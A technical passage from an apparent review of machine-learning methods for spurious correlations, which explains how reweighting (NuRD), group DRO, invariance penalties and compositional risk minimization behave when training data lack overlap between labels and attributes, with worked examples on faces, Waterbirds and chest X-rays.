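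IOSS was tested on samples from four image datasets in which the true features had correlations above 0.8. These features were paired with deliberately mixed versions, and IOSS identified the unmixed version in 89% to 99.8% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, did so in 7% to 86%. In an illustration with one of these datasets, the correlated sample consisted of the first 5,000 images from a sorted list and 700 drawn at random from the rest. The 700 images are important because they supply combinations of features that the first 5,000 lack.

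Theorem 7 holds in only one direction, so features can have independent support without being disentangled. If two features run from 0 to 1 and the second never exceeds the first, their scatter plot is a triangle. Replacing the second feature with its ratio to the first turns the plot into a full square. A method that rewards independent support would therefore score the new pair higher than the original, even though the ratio mixes the two features. The 2022 preprint included a theorem that independent support identifies the features under certain further assumptions, and a footnote thanked five colleagues for a counterexample to an earlier version. The journal article drops the theorem and relies on results from separate papers for the case where the features are already known up to a linear mixture. Independent support helps in that case because a rotated rectangle no longer fills a rectangle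 aligned with the axes.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, arrived at the same principle without the causal argument. In their example, cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. They require full support only for each pair of features, because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many features. Across more than 20,000 trained models, their method improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over earlier methods, and accuracy under shifts by up to 28%. Requiring only pairwise support helps when combinations of three or more features are rare, but not when the missing combination is a pair, such as women with moustaches.

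More recent work aims to depend less on which combinations of features occur. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define features by how they act on the image, so the definition doesn't depend on how often they occur together. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) allows correlated features but relies on sharp jumps in their joint density. Each jump has to appear at the same value of one feature whatever the values of the others. There can be no jump inside an empty region, because the density is zero throughout, which suggests that a large enough gap would break this condition too. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that dependent features are not identifiable in general, and recovers them when their support is known. One form of its condition is an overlap requirement on unlabelled features: the copula, which is the joint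 distribution after each feature has been converted to ranks, must have full support.

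## Reweighting and invariance: Waterbirds and chest X-rays

Unlike CAUSAL-REP, the methods in this section require the spurious attribute, or nuisance, to be identified and recorded for every training example. They try to break its link with the label, either by giving more weight to examples that contradict the correlation or by penalizing representations that carry information about the nuisance. Both approaches fail when a group is empty, but in different ways.

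### A family of distributions with one changing part

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, introduced Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD). Their starting assumption is that the training and test data belong to one family of distributions over a label $y$, a nuisance $z$ and an input $x$:

$$p_D(y,z,x)=p(y)\,p_D(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y).$$

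Only the middle factor differs between members of the family. For faces, the share of women and the range of appearances among women with moustaches are the same everywhere, but the proportion of women who have moustaches may change.

The positivity condition, stated immediately after this equation, is that $p_D(z\mid y)$ must be greater than zero for every label that occurs and every nuisance value in the family. The 1,000-face table violates this condition, so the paper's guarantees do not cover it.

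The target is the nuisance-randomized distribution, in which label and nuisance are independent but everything else stays as it was:

$$p_{\perp}(x,y,z)=p(y)\,p_{\text{tr}}(z)\,p(x\mid y,z)=\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{tr}}(y\mid z)}\;p_{\text{tr}}(x,y,z).$$

The second equality shows how to get this from the training data, by weighting each example by $p(y)/p(y\mid z)$. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals $p(z)/p(z\mid y)$, which is the inverse probability weight from the drug study, with the moustache as the treatment, multiplied by $p(z)$.

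NuRD also has a generative version, which trains a model of $p(x\mid y,z)$ and generates new images with label and nuisance drawn independently. Such a model could generate a woman with a moustache even if the training data had no examples of one, but the result would depend on how the model combines the two features.

### Why balanced data is not enough

Balancing makes the nuisance useless as a predictor on its own, but it can still cause errors when a feature mixes nuisance and label. In an example from the paper, the label $y$ is a number, the nuisance $z$ is roughly $a\cdot y$, and the input is two measurements, a noisy $y-z$ and a less noisy $y+z$. In balanced data $a$ is 0, and the best predictor relies more on the second measurement because it is less noisy. If $a$ is −2 in the test data, $y+z$ is roughly $-y$, so the second measurement tends to have the opposite sign from $y$. Puli's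 doctoral thesis, *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (2024), which includes the NuRD work, describes shifts of this kind, in which a model trained on balanced data can do worse than random guessing.

The remedy is an uncorrelating representation $r(x)$, which makes the label and the nuisance conditionally independent given $r(x)$ under the nuisance-randomized distribution. In the example, the sum of the two measurements is an uncorrelating representation because $z$ cancels out, leaving $2y$ plus noise.

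Puli and colleagues measure performance by how close a model's label probabilities come to the true ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. For any uncorrelating representation, and any test distribution in the family,

$$\text{Perf}(r)=\text{Perf}(\text{label frequencies only})+E_{p_{\text{te}}(y,z)}\,\text{KL}\Big[p(r\mid y,z)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{y'}p(y')\,p(r\mid y',z)\Big].$$

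The last term cannot be negative, so the model never does worse than someone who ignores the image and goes by how common each label is. A further theorem concerns the choice among uncorrelating representations. If one of them makes all the others redundant for predicting the label, it performs at least as well as the others on every member of the family, and it is also the most informative about the label in the balanced data. That gives the algorithm something to maximize:

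$$E_{p_\perp}\big[\log p(y\mid r(x))\big]-\lambda\,I\big([y,r(x)];z\big).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if the label and representation together are independent of the nuisance. A second network, the critic, estimates $I$ by learning to distinguish real examples from copies with shuffled nuisance values.

### Results on birds and X-rays

Puli and colleagues made their own split of Waterbirds, with 90% of the training waterbirds on water and 90% of the training landbirds on land. The test set reversed these proportions. They used the border of each image as the nuisance, which is everything outside the central 196 by 196 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. With this choice, the developer doesn't have to cut out every bird by hand, and NuRD needs the border separately only during training.

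The chest X-rays came from two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. MIMIC supplied 90% of the training images with pneumonia, and CheXpert supplied 90% of the healthy ones. These proportions were again reversed in the test set. The nuisance was the outer four-pixel border of each 32-by-32-pixel image, which leaves out the lungs but can still reveal differences between scanners and hospitals.

The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, using the reweighting version of NuRD. The two labels are equally common in the Waterbirds and chest X-ray test sets, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

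| Task | ERM, held-out training data | ERM, test | NuRD, test | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | 84% | 39% | 58% | 62%, best linear uncorrelating representation |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75%, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 83% | 90%, model trained on balanced backgrounds |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 61% | none |

NuRD produced a large improvement on Waterbirds, but it lowered accuracy by six points, to 85%, on data like the training set. On X-rays, it raised accuracy from worse than guessing to moderately better than guessing, though Puli and colleagues acknowledge that 61% is too low for clinical use. The generative version reached only 41% on X-rays, and its Waterbirds classifiers were no better than chance on real images.

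These experiments satisfy positivity by design, because a tenth of each class contradicts the correlation. In Waterbirds, that is about 350 of the 3,510 training images. If the nuisance were just the type of background, the weights would be $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for images that follow the correlation and $0.5/0.1=5$ for those that contradict it, so no single image would have much influence.

When the nuisance is an image's border, we can't check overlap by counting how often each border appears with each label, because every border is unique. A network has to estimate $p(y\mid z)$, and a network that memorizes its training data will assign every training image's label a probability of 1. All the weights then equal $p(y)$, and reweighting doesn't remove the correlation. Puli and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting, in which the weights for one part of the data come from a network trained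 on the rest. Cross-fitting prevents false certainty, but it can't supply the missing cases where a border really does determine the label.

### The weights on 1,000 faces

The face table shows what reweighting does when a group is empty. The label is "man" or "woman" and the nuisance is the moustache. Men make up 53% of the photographs, all of the people with moustaches, and 60 of the 530 people without moustaches. The weight is therefore $0.53/1=0.53$ for a man with a moustache, $0.53/(60/530)=4.68$ for a man without one, and $0.47/(470/530)=0.53$ for a woman without one.

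| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count | Count if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, moustache | 470 | 0.53 | 249 | 249 |
| Man, no moustache | 60 | 4.68 | 281 | 281 |
| Woman, moustache | 0 | undefined | 0 | 221 |
| Woman, no moustache | 470 | 0.53 | 249 | 249 |

Reweighting gives three of the groups exactly their share of the balanced distribution, but the fourth, women with moustaches, gets no weight when it should get 22%. Giving clean-shaven men more weight helps against the moustache rule, lowering its accuracy from 94% to 64%. The correlation between sex and moustache also falls, from 0.89 to 0.47. But the weighted data still contains no women with moustaches, so the either-cue rule, which answers "man" for a male face or a moustache, remains perfect on that data. On the balanced distribution it would score 78%.

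NuRD's second step can't detect the difference either. Its penalty splits into two parts:

$$I([y,r];z)=I(y;z)+I(r;z\mid y).$$

The first part is above zero for every representation, because label and moustache are still related after weighting. The second part measures how much the representation varies with the moustache among people of the same sex. Whether $r$ is the output of the face rule or of the either-cue rule, it is "man" for every man in the data and "woman" for every woman, so the second part is zero. Both rules also predict the label perfectly, and they score identically on NuRD's objective.

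If we replace one of the 470 women with a woman who has a moustache, positivity holds, and her weight is $0.47/(1/471)\approx221$. This one photograph makes up more than a fifth of the balanced distribution and counts about 400 times as much as a photograph of any other woman. A common measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 20 for the 1,000 photographs. If the annotator mistook a shadow for a moustache, the correction would depend on a mislabeled photograph.

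### Fifty-six waterbirds on land

The original Waterbirds training set lies between these extremes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the four group sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 but attach them to the wrong groups. The description of the dataset by Sagawa and colleagues shows that the 56 are waterbirds on land and that 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background.

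| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Waterbirds are 23.2% of the images but only 1.6% of those with a land background, so each waterbird on land gets a weight of about 15. The 56 such images make up 17% of the weighted data. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 1,190, a considerable loss, but much less severe than in the example with a single woman with a moustache.

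Even without reweighting, a few contrary examples greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues generated versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, and trained ordinary ERM networks on them. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with balanced backgrounds, 73.8% when 95% of the birds were on their usual background, and 38.4% when all of them were. Removing the contrary 5% of images therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by 35 percentage points.

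### Minimizing the worst group's loss

A weight fixed in advance may be too large for a group that is easy to learn and too small for a difficult one. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group. At each step it draws examples from a group, multiplies that group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with high losses gradually come to dominate the training.

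Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with upweighting, which samples every group equally often. Their third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign that the sentences contradict each other.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
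| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These results depend on stopping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. When every training loss is close to zero, the worst group's loss is too, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct. With standard settings on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A much stronger penalty on large network weights lowered ERM to 37.8% and raised group DRO to 86.7%. The Waterbirds results also benefited from settings chosen on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

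An empty group has no examples from which to calculate a loss, so it cannot be the group with the highest loss. Group DRO is meant to protect against every test distribution that is a mixture of the training groups, but no mixture of men with moustaches, men without moustaches and women without moustaches includes women with moustaches. On the face table, group DRO would therefore reject the moustache rule but could not choose between the face rule and the either-cue rule.

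One refinement in the paper adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. It would not help with an empty group, because the added term would be infinite for every model and so could not be used to choose between them.

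### Penalties for depending on the attribute

Invariance penalties constrain the representation instead of reweighting examples. One version requires the representation $r$ to be independent of the attribute $z$, and another requires this only among examples with the same label. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines a class of shifts for which "invariant" has an exact meaning, and derives conditions under which different methods succeed or fail at finding the invariant part of the data. The appropriate version depends on the causal structure of the problem, and whether it can be enforced with the available data depends on overlap.

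Both versions of the penalty are useless when the correlation is complete. If every man has a moustache and no woman does, then $P(r\mid z)$ and $P(r\mid y)$ are the same two distributions, so a representation that is independent of the moustache is also independent of sex. The first penalty therefore removes the core feature along with the nuisance, and no classifier built on the resulting representation can beat guessing. The second penalty, which requires independence given the label, removes nothing. The moustache doesn't vary within either class, so every representation meets the requirement, even one that records only the moustache.

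With one empty group, full independence still greatly reduces accuracy. In the face table, all the people with moustaches are men and only 11% of the others are. A classifier that is independent of moustaches must predict "man" equally often in both sets. The best such classifier gets all 530 faces without moustaches right but labels only 11% of the men with moustaches as men, which gives 583 correct answers out of 1,000. The face rule would get all 1,000 right, but the penalty excludes it. Applying the NuRD weights before the constraint raises the best possible accuracy to 85%. The constraint would leave accuracy unchanged only if the fourth group existed and received its full weight.

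Independence given the label is a weaker condition, and here the data can enforce it in only one class. Among men, the representation must have the same distribution with and without a moustache, which rules out the moustache rule. The data contain no women with moustaches to compare with those without, so the either-cue rule satisfies the condition. Puli and colleagues mention this obstacle when explaining why they did not compare NuRD with methods that match distributions across environments (sources of data with different correlations). If each nuisance value serves as an environment, some environments have only one label, so there is nothing to match. They also point out that environments defined by colour have no images in common, so a model can learn separate rules for red and green images.

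### Support and lost information

As the example of points in a square from Johansson and colleagues showed, matching a representation's distribution in training and test cannot replace overlap. Their bound on the test error of a classifier that uses a representation has three terms:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{weighted training error}+M\cdot(\text{support gap})+\eta.$$

The first term reweights the training examples to resemble the test data wherever the training density is at least some threshold $\epsilon$. The support gap is the share of test data in regions below that threshold minus the share of training data there, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra error from discarding information in the representation that mattered more in the test data than in training. Measuring $\eta$ requires test labels, which the developer does not have.

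An example shows how the terms trade off. The training set has 500 men with moustaches and 500 women without, and the test set is divided equally among the four combinations of sex and moustache. Each error has a loss of 1, and none of the classifiers below makes an error on the training set.

| What the representation keeps | Weighted training error | Support gap | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
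| Moustache only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Keeping both features leaves half of the test set with combinations that never appeared in training, so the bound allows an error of 50%. Dropping either feature closes this gap in coverage. Dropping the moustache solves the problem, but dropping the face only moves the error into $\eta$, which the developer cannot observe.

The choice of threshold $\epsilon$ also determines how near-violations are treated. A very rare group receives a large, unstable weight if the threshold is low, but a higher threshold moves the group into the support gap, where the bound uses the worst case for that group.

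Matching distributions can do harm even when support is sufficient. Johansson and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network, which penalizes differences between the training and test representations, on all ten handwritten digits, then removed more and more of the digits from the unlabelled test data. Every digit left in the test data also appeared in training, so ordinary training should have been enough. The adversarial network did steadily worse as digits were removed, because the penalty pushed it to match the representations of ten digits to those of fewer.

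Transfer is still possible when the training data lack support at the pixel level. In a common benchmark, the training images are plain digits and the test images are similar digits over colour photographs, so the two sets share essentially no images. Earlier studies nonetheless reported more than 55% accuracy after training on plain digits alone, and more than 80% when training also used unlabelled test images. Some representation evidently works for both sets, though finding it would have been unnecessary if the training data had sufficient support.

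### Fair representations and an unstated condition

Fairness research uses the same penalties with a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, in place of the nuisance. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask when this can improve accuracy. They call a fair representation effective if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label in the test data. They prove that a representation cannot be both when training and test data have the same distribution. Sensitive information that ordinary training uses helps to predict the label, and it also helps on test data from the same distribution, so a representation that removes it is not harmless.

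Jones and colleagues' experiments covered five medical image datasets and 660 training runs. When training and test data came from the same source, the fair method was less accurate than ERM or about as accurate on all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They then biased only the training data, by dropping samples from one group of patients, corrupting its images or corrupting its labels. The fair method helped only when the images were corrupted and the sensitive attribute was easy to read from them. It brought little benefit when samples were dropped. Dropping samples is the kind of bias closest to Waterbirds, because it changes how often label and attribute occur together.

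The proof assumes that an ordinary model uses only the information needed to predict the label. In the paper's example of skin lesions, a model would ignore skin colour if the lesion itself were enough. But if every malignant lesion in the training set is on light skin and every benign one is on dark skin, either the lesion or skin colour is enough to predict the label, and the assumption does not determine which one the model uses. Such a dataset is even "unbiased" by the paper's definition, since skin colour adds no information about the label once the lesion is known. The proof therefore needs some overlap between lesion type and skin colour, a condition that the main text does not state.

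Other papers state positivity more explicitly. Puli and colleagues include it in the definition of their family, and Johansson and colleagues list sufficient support as a numbered assumption. Sagawa and colleagues have no separate condition, although their restriction to mixtures of training groups has much the same effect. Papers that reuse a method can also omit the condition. *Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) extends NuRD to models that learn many related tasks, and divides by the same $p(y\mid z)$. It does not include positivity among its key assumptions, which concern the variety of tasks and environments, their independence from each other, and the absence of the nuisance at test time. The omission has no consequences in its experiments, because the nuisance follows a normal distribution for each label and every value is therefore possible with either label.

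## One missing group: compositional risk minimization

Reweighting and invariance penalties need examples from every group. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier can be trained without examples from one group if the inputs follow a particular kind of distribution. The method, CRM, uses the existing groups to learn what the label and the spurious attribute each contribute to an image. It then adds the two contributions for the group that has no images.

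CRM addresses compositional shift, which has two conditions. First, as with NuRD, only the sizes of the groups may change between training and test, not what the images within a group look like. Second, the test data must include a combination of label and attribute that is absent from training, but every label and attribute value must appear in training. Women with moustaches meet the second condition in the 1,000-face table, because it includes women and people with moustaches but no women with moustaches. Women with beards would not meet it, because nobody in the table has a beard.

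### Energies that add

An energy is a number that measures how badly an image fits a description, so a low energy means a good fit and a high probability. Let $g=(g_1,\dots,g_m)$ be a group defined by $m$ properties, such as type of bird and type of background. In an additive energy distribution, each property has its own energy, and the total is their sum:

$$p(x\mid g)=\frac{1}{Z(g)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,g_i)\Big).$$

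The partition function $Z(g)$ scales the density so that it integrates to 1. An image of a waterbird on land has to fit both "waterbird" and "land" to be likely, because a high energy for either one makes the whole density small. Each energy can be any function of the image that a deep network can compute, but no energy can depend jointly on the bird and the background. The theory also assumes that every image has positive density, however small, in every group.

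Now suppose that the training data has no waterbirds on land. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})=\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})-\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})+\log p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})+\text{constant}.$$

The first two terms on the right capture how land differs from water, using only landbirds. Adding that difference to the term for waterbirds on water gives the term for waterbirds on land.

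### The discrete affine hull

To find out which missing groups can be reconstructed in this way, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a list of zeros and ones. The first two positions stand for waterbird and landbird, and the last two for water and land. The Waterbirds calculation is then

$$\underbrace{[0,1,0,1]}_{\text{landbird, land}}-\underbrace{[0,1,1,0]}_{\text{landbird, water}}+\underbrace{[1,0,1,0]}_{\text{waterbird, water}}=\underbrace{[1,0,0,1]}_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

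The weights are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. A weighted sum of this kind is called an affine combination. The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of all groups whose lists are affine combinations of the training groups' lists. If $\sigma(g)$ is the list for group $g$, then $g'$ is in the hull when

$$\sigma(g')=\sum_{g\in\text{train}}\alpha_g\,\sigma(g),\qquad \sum_{g\in\text{train}}\alpha_g=1.$$

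Theorem 1 concerns a true distribution and a learned one that both have additive energies. If they agree on every training group, they agree on every group in the hull. The proof has four steps:

1. On a training group the two densities are equal, so their total energies differ by at most a constant $C(g)$ that does not depend on the image.
2. A group's total energy is the sum of the energies that its list selects. The energy of $g'$ is therefore the same weighted sum of training-group energies in both distributions.
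3. The two energies for $g'$ then differ by $\sum_g\alpha_g C(g)$, which again does not depend on the image.
4. Both densities must integrate to 1, so their partition functions absorb this constant and the densities are equal.

With only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the correlation is complete, and every affine combination has the form

$$\alpha\,[1,0,1,0]+(1-\alpha)\,[0,1,0,1]=[\alpha,\,1-\alpha,\,\alpha,\,1-\alpha].$$

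To produce waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ would have to be both 1 and 0. The hull contains only the two groups already in the training data, so CRM does not help.

A better proof would not change this, because two models can match the training data perfectly and still disagree about both missing groups. Adding any function $h(x)$ to the energy for "waterbird" and subtracting it from the energy for "water" leaves the total energy of waterbirds on water unchanged. The total for landbirds on land also stays the same, since it includes neither energy. But the total for waterbirds on land changes by $h(x)$, and the total for landbirds on water changes by $-h(x)$. Mahajan and colleagues use this construction to prove that nothing outside the hull is identifiable from additive energies alone.

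The hull grows quickly in larger tables. With two properties, suppose we link any two training groups that share a value. If these links connect all the training groups, the hull contains every combination of their values. A table with 60 labels and 6 attribute values has 360 groups, but 65 well-chosen training groups are enough for the hull to contain them all. In a simulation with two properties of up to 50 values each, CRM was about 90% accurate on all groups after training on 20% of them.

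### Two training steps

Learning $p(x\mid g)$ directly would require computing the partition function, which is an integral over all possible images. CRM trains a classifier instead. For Waterbirds, the network outputs four energies for each image, one each for waterbird, landbird, water and land.

In the first step, it learns to predict the whole group, bird and background together. The score of a training group is

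$$-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)+\log\hat p(g)-\hat B(g),$$

where $\hat p(g)$ is the group's share of the training data and $\hat B(g)$ is a learned offset, or bias, that stands in for $\log Z(g)$. The usual softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

These scores cannot include the missing group, since its share is zero and nothing in the data determines its bias. The second step therefore replaces both terms. The new shares are those expected in the test data, or equal shares if nobody knows them. The new bias comes from an average over the training images:

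$$B^\star(g)=\log E_{x\sim\text{train}}\left[\frac{\exp(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a))}{\sum_{g'\in\text{train}}\exp(-E_1(x,y')-E_2(x,a')+\log\hat p(g')-\hat B(g'))}\right].$$

If the classifier is exact, the denominator is the density of the training images, apart from a factor that cancels. The average therefore weights each image in inverse proportion to its density and recovers the missing partition function. This is inverse probability weighting again, applied to images instead of patients. It requires some overlap between the images of the existing groups and those of the missing group, which is why CRM assumes positive density everywhere. CRM replaces the requirement that labels and attributes overlap with the requirements that images overlap and energies are additive.

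To classify a bird, the method adds up the group probabilities over both backgrounds. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are points in a plane, and each of two attributes is 1 or −1. Each group is a round normal distribution with variance 1, centred on its two attribute values. Training includes every group except the one centred on $(-1,-1)$. With unlimited data, the best ordinary classifier of the first attribute would be right on only about 46% of points from the missing group, which is worse than guessing. CRM would be right on 84%, the same as on every other group.

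Theorem 2 guarantees this kind of success if the missing group is in the hull, the test shares are correct, and the classifier is exact for every possible image. A real network trained without waterbirds on land has to extrapolate its energies for such images, and the theorem does not cover errors in those energies.

### Discarding each group in turn

Mahajan and colleagues adapted standard benchmarks by deleting one group from the training and validation data while leaving the test data unchanged. They repeated this for every group in five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) and CivilComments (online comments labeled for toxicity, with one of eight demographic identities as the attribute). The sixth dataset, NICO++, has 60 classes of objects in six contexts, and 23 of its 360 groups were already missing from training. They chose every method's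 settings without data from the missing groups.

The baselines included ERM, group DRO, logit correction (LC) and supervised logit adjustment (sLA). The last two shift a classifier's scores according to how often labels and attributes occur together. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, both as percentages averaged over the choice of discarded group and three training runs. The worst group can be any group in the test data, not just the discarded one.

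| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | LC | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9 / 43.0 | 77.9 / 42.3 | 88.3 / 75.5 | 89.3 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 78.7 |
| CelebA | 85.8 / 39.0 | 89.2 / 67.8 | 91.1 / 57.4 | 90.9 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 81.8 |
| MetaShift | 85.7 / 60.5 | 86.0 / 63.8 | 88.5 / 68.2 | 88.4 / 63.0 | 87.6 / 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 68.4 / 7.5 | 70.4 / 34.3 | 75.9 / 54.3 | 76.4 / 55.0 | 74.3 / 58.7 |
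| CivilComments | 80.4 / 55.9 | 80.1 / 61.6 | 80.7 / 65.7 | 80.6 / 65.6 | 83.7 / 67.9 |
| NICO++ | 85.0 / 35.3 | 84.0 / 36.7 | 85.0 / 35.3 | 85.0 / 33.0 | 84.7 / 40.3 |

CRM has the best worst-group accuracy on all six datasets. The margin is 14 points on CelebA but only 1.4 on Waterbirds. The NICO++ result is weak evidence because its standard error is 4.3 points. On Waterbirds, discarding a group lowered worst-group accuracy on average from 87.3% to 42.3% for group DRO, but only from 86.0% to 78.7% for CRM.

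Results varied widely around these averages, depending on which group was missing. When CelebA had no blond women, CRM's worst-group accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 71.7% for group DRO, 21.0% for LC and 4.0% for ERM. When it had no blond men, CRM scored 88.0% and the best baseline scored 55.3%. Adding glasses, hats and earrings as attributes gave CelebA 32 groups. With one of these groups discarded, CRM's worst-group accuracy averaged 63.2%, and LC, the next best method, averaged 34.3%.

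Both replacements in the second step improve worst-group accuracy. With the learned bias instead of $B^\star$, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA. Equal group shares protect rare groups but lower average accuracy. Using the true group shares of the CelebA test set instead raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3%, but cut worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%.

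### Where CRM loses

Some baseline beats CRM in every dataset with results for individual groups. These are among the clearest cases, with worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Discarded group | CRM | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | (1,0) | 68.3 | 71.0, LC |
| CivilComments | (1,4) | 60.0 | 70.7, LC |
| MultiNLI | neutral sentence pairs with negation | 62.3 | 75.3, LC |
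| MetaShift | indoor cats | 73.3 | 80.3, ERM |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 73.0 | 78.7, sLA |
| CelebA | men without blond hair | 85.0 | 86.7, ERM |

In CivilComments, the first number in brackets is the toxicity label and the second is the identity. CRM came first in all eight cases where the discarded group had label 0, but in only two of the eight where the discarded group had label 1.

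CRM's advantage is that its worst case is less bad. Across all 16 CivilComments cases, the lowest worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for CRM, 55.0% for sLA and 53.7% for LC. On MultiNLI, it was 31.0%, 19.7% and 20.0%, respectively. CRM's 31.0% is still poor, since random guessing among three classes would get about 33%. Developers cannot measure which method best handles a group they have no data for, so a method that seldom fails badly is attractive even if another often scores higher.

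CRM also has somewhat lower worst-group accuracy than some other methods when no group is missing. On the original Waterbirds data, it scored 86.0%, compared with 89.7% for sLA. On MetaShift, it scored 74.7%, compared with 80.7% for group DRO.

Another limitation is that CRM needs an attribute label as well as a class label for every training example. Mahajan and colleagues suggest combining CRM with methods that infer the attribute, but leave this to future work.

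### When label and attribute interact

The additive formula fails if the background changes how a bird looks. Suppose legs are visible in 90% of photographs of landbirds, on land or on water, but in only 10% of photographs of waterbirds on water, because those birds are swimming. For waterbirds on land, the formula gives visible legs a weight of $0.9\times0.1/0.9=0.1$ and hidden legs a weight of $0.1\times0.9/0.1=0.9$, so it predicts visible legs in 10% of those photographs. If waterbirds walk on land, the true figure may be 90%. CRM would then treat visible legs on land as nine-to-one evidence for a landbird, although both kinds of bird show their legs equally often there.

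As with the additive label scores for faces, no amount of data from the three existing groups could reveal this mistake, because one of the four energies is redundant and the other three can fit any three positive densities exactly. A larger table can reveal such a mistake. In NICO++, 65 free energies must fit 337 training groups, so a strong interaction would show up as a poor fit.

Waterbirds is an easy test of the additive assumption because its birds are pasted onto backgrounds, so the background doesn't affect how the bird looks. CelebA is a more convincing test because its photographs are real. Moustaches could be harder than blond hair because women's moustaches are often fainter than men's, and the additive formula would combine a female face with the kind of moustache seen on men in the training data.

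Mahajan and colleagues argue that additive energies are less restrictive than they seem. Unlike earlier theories in which the image itself is a sum of parts, theirs lets shape, size and colour affect the same pixels in complicated ways while each has its own energy. They are right, but a joint effect such as swimming is still not additive.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to some interactions. Its model applies to the hidden concepts behind the image, and allows an interaction term for a pair of attributes if the data includes examples with that pair. With three yes-or-no attributes and interactions only between pairs, seven groups determine the eighth. This does not help with two attributes, because the interaction between "waterbird" and "land" could only be learned from waterbirds on land, which is the missing group.

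Other assumptions can replace additivity. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) predicts the effects of drug combinations from data on one drug at a time. In its model, random noise enters before a nonlinear function instead of after it, so the spread of outcomes for single drugs gives information about how the function behaves at higher combined doses. The interaction part must also rise or fall steadily with the noise. As with additive energies, the accuracy of predictions for unseen combinations depends on how well these assumptions hold.

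Even when the true rule is additive, a model may learn a different rule. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses kernel models, which predict from similarities between inputs. If their features also encode whole combinations, training puts some weight on them and distorts predictions for new combinations, which the paper calls a memorization leak. CRM adds its energies in the final layer, but the layers below can still mix bird and background.

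### Benchmarks and later methods

Benchmarks use similar names for different problems. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines attribute generalization as a shift in which an attribute has zero probability within a class in training but appears with that class in the test data. Three of its 12 datasets have this shift. Two of them, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no attribute labels, so CRM could not train on them. The third, NICO++, is closer to a compositional shift, but its standard validation set contains all 360 groups, so developers can tune a method on combinations that are supposed to be missing. Mahajan and colleagues removed those combinations from the validation set.

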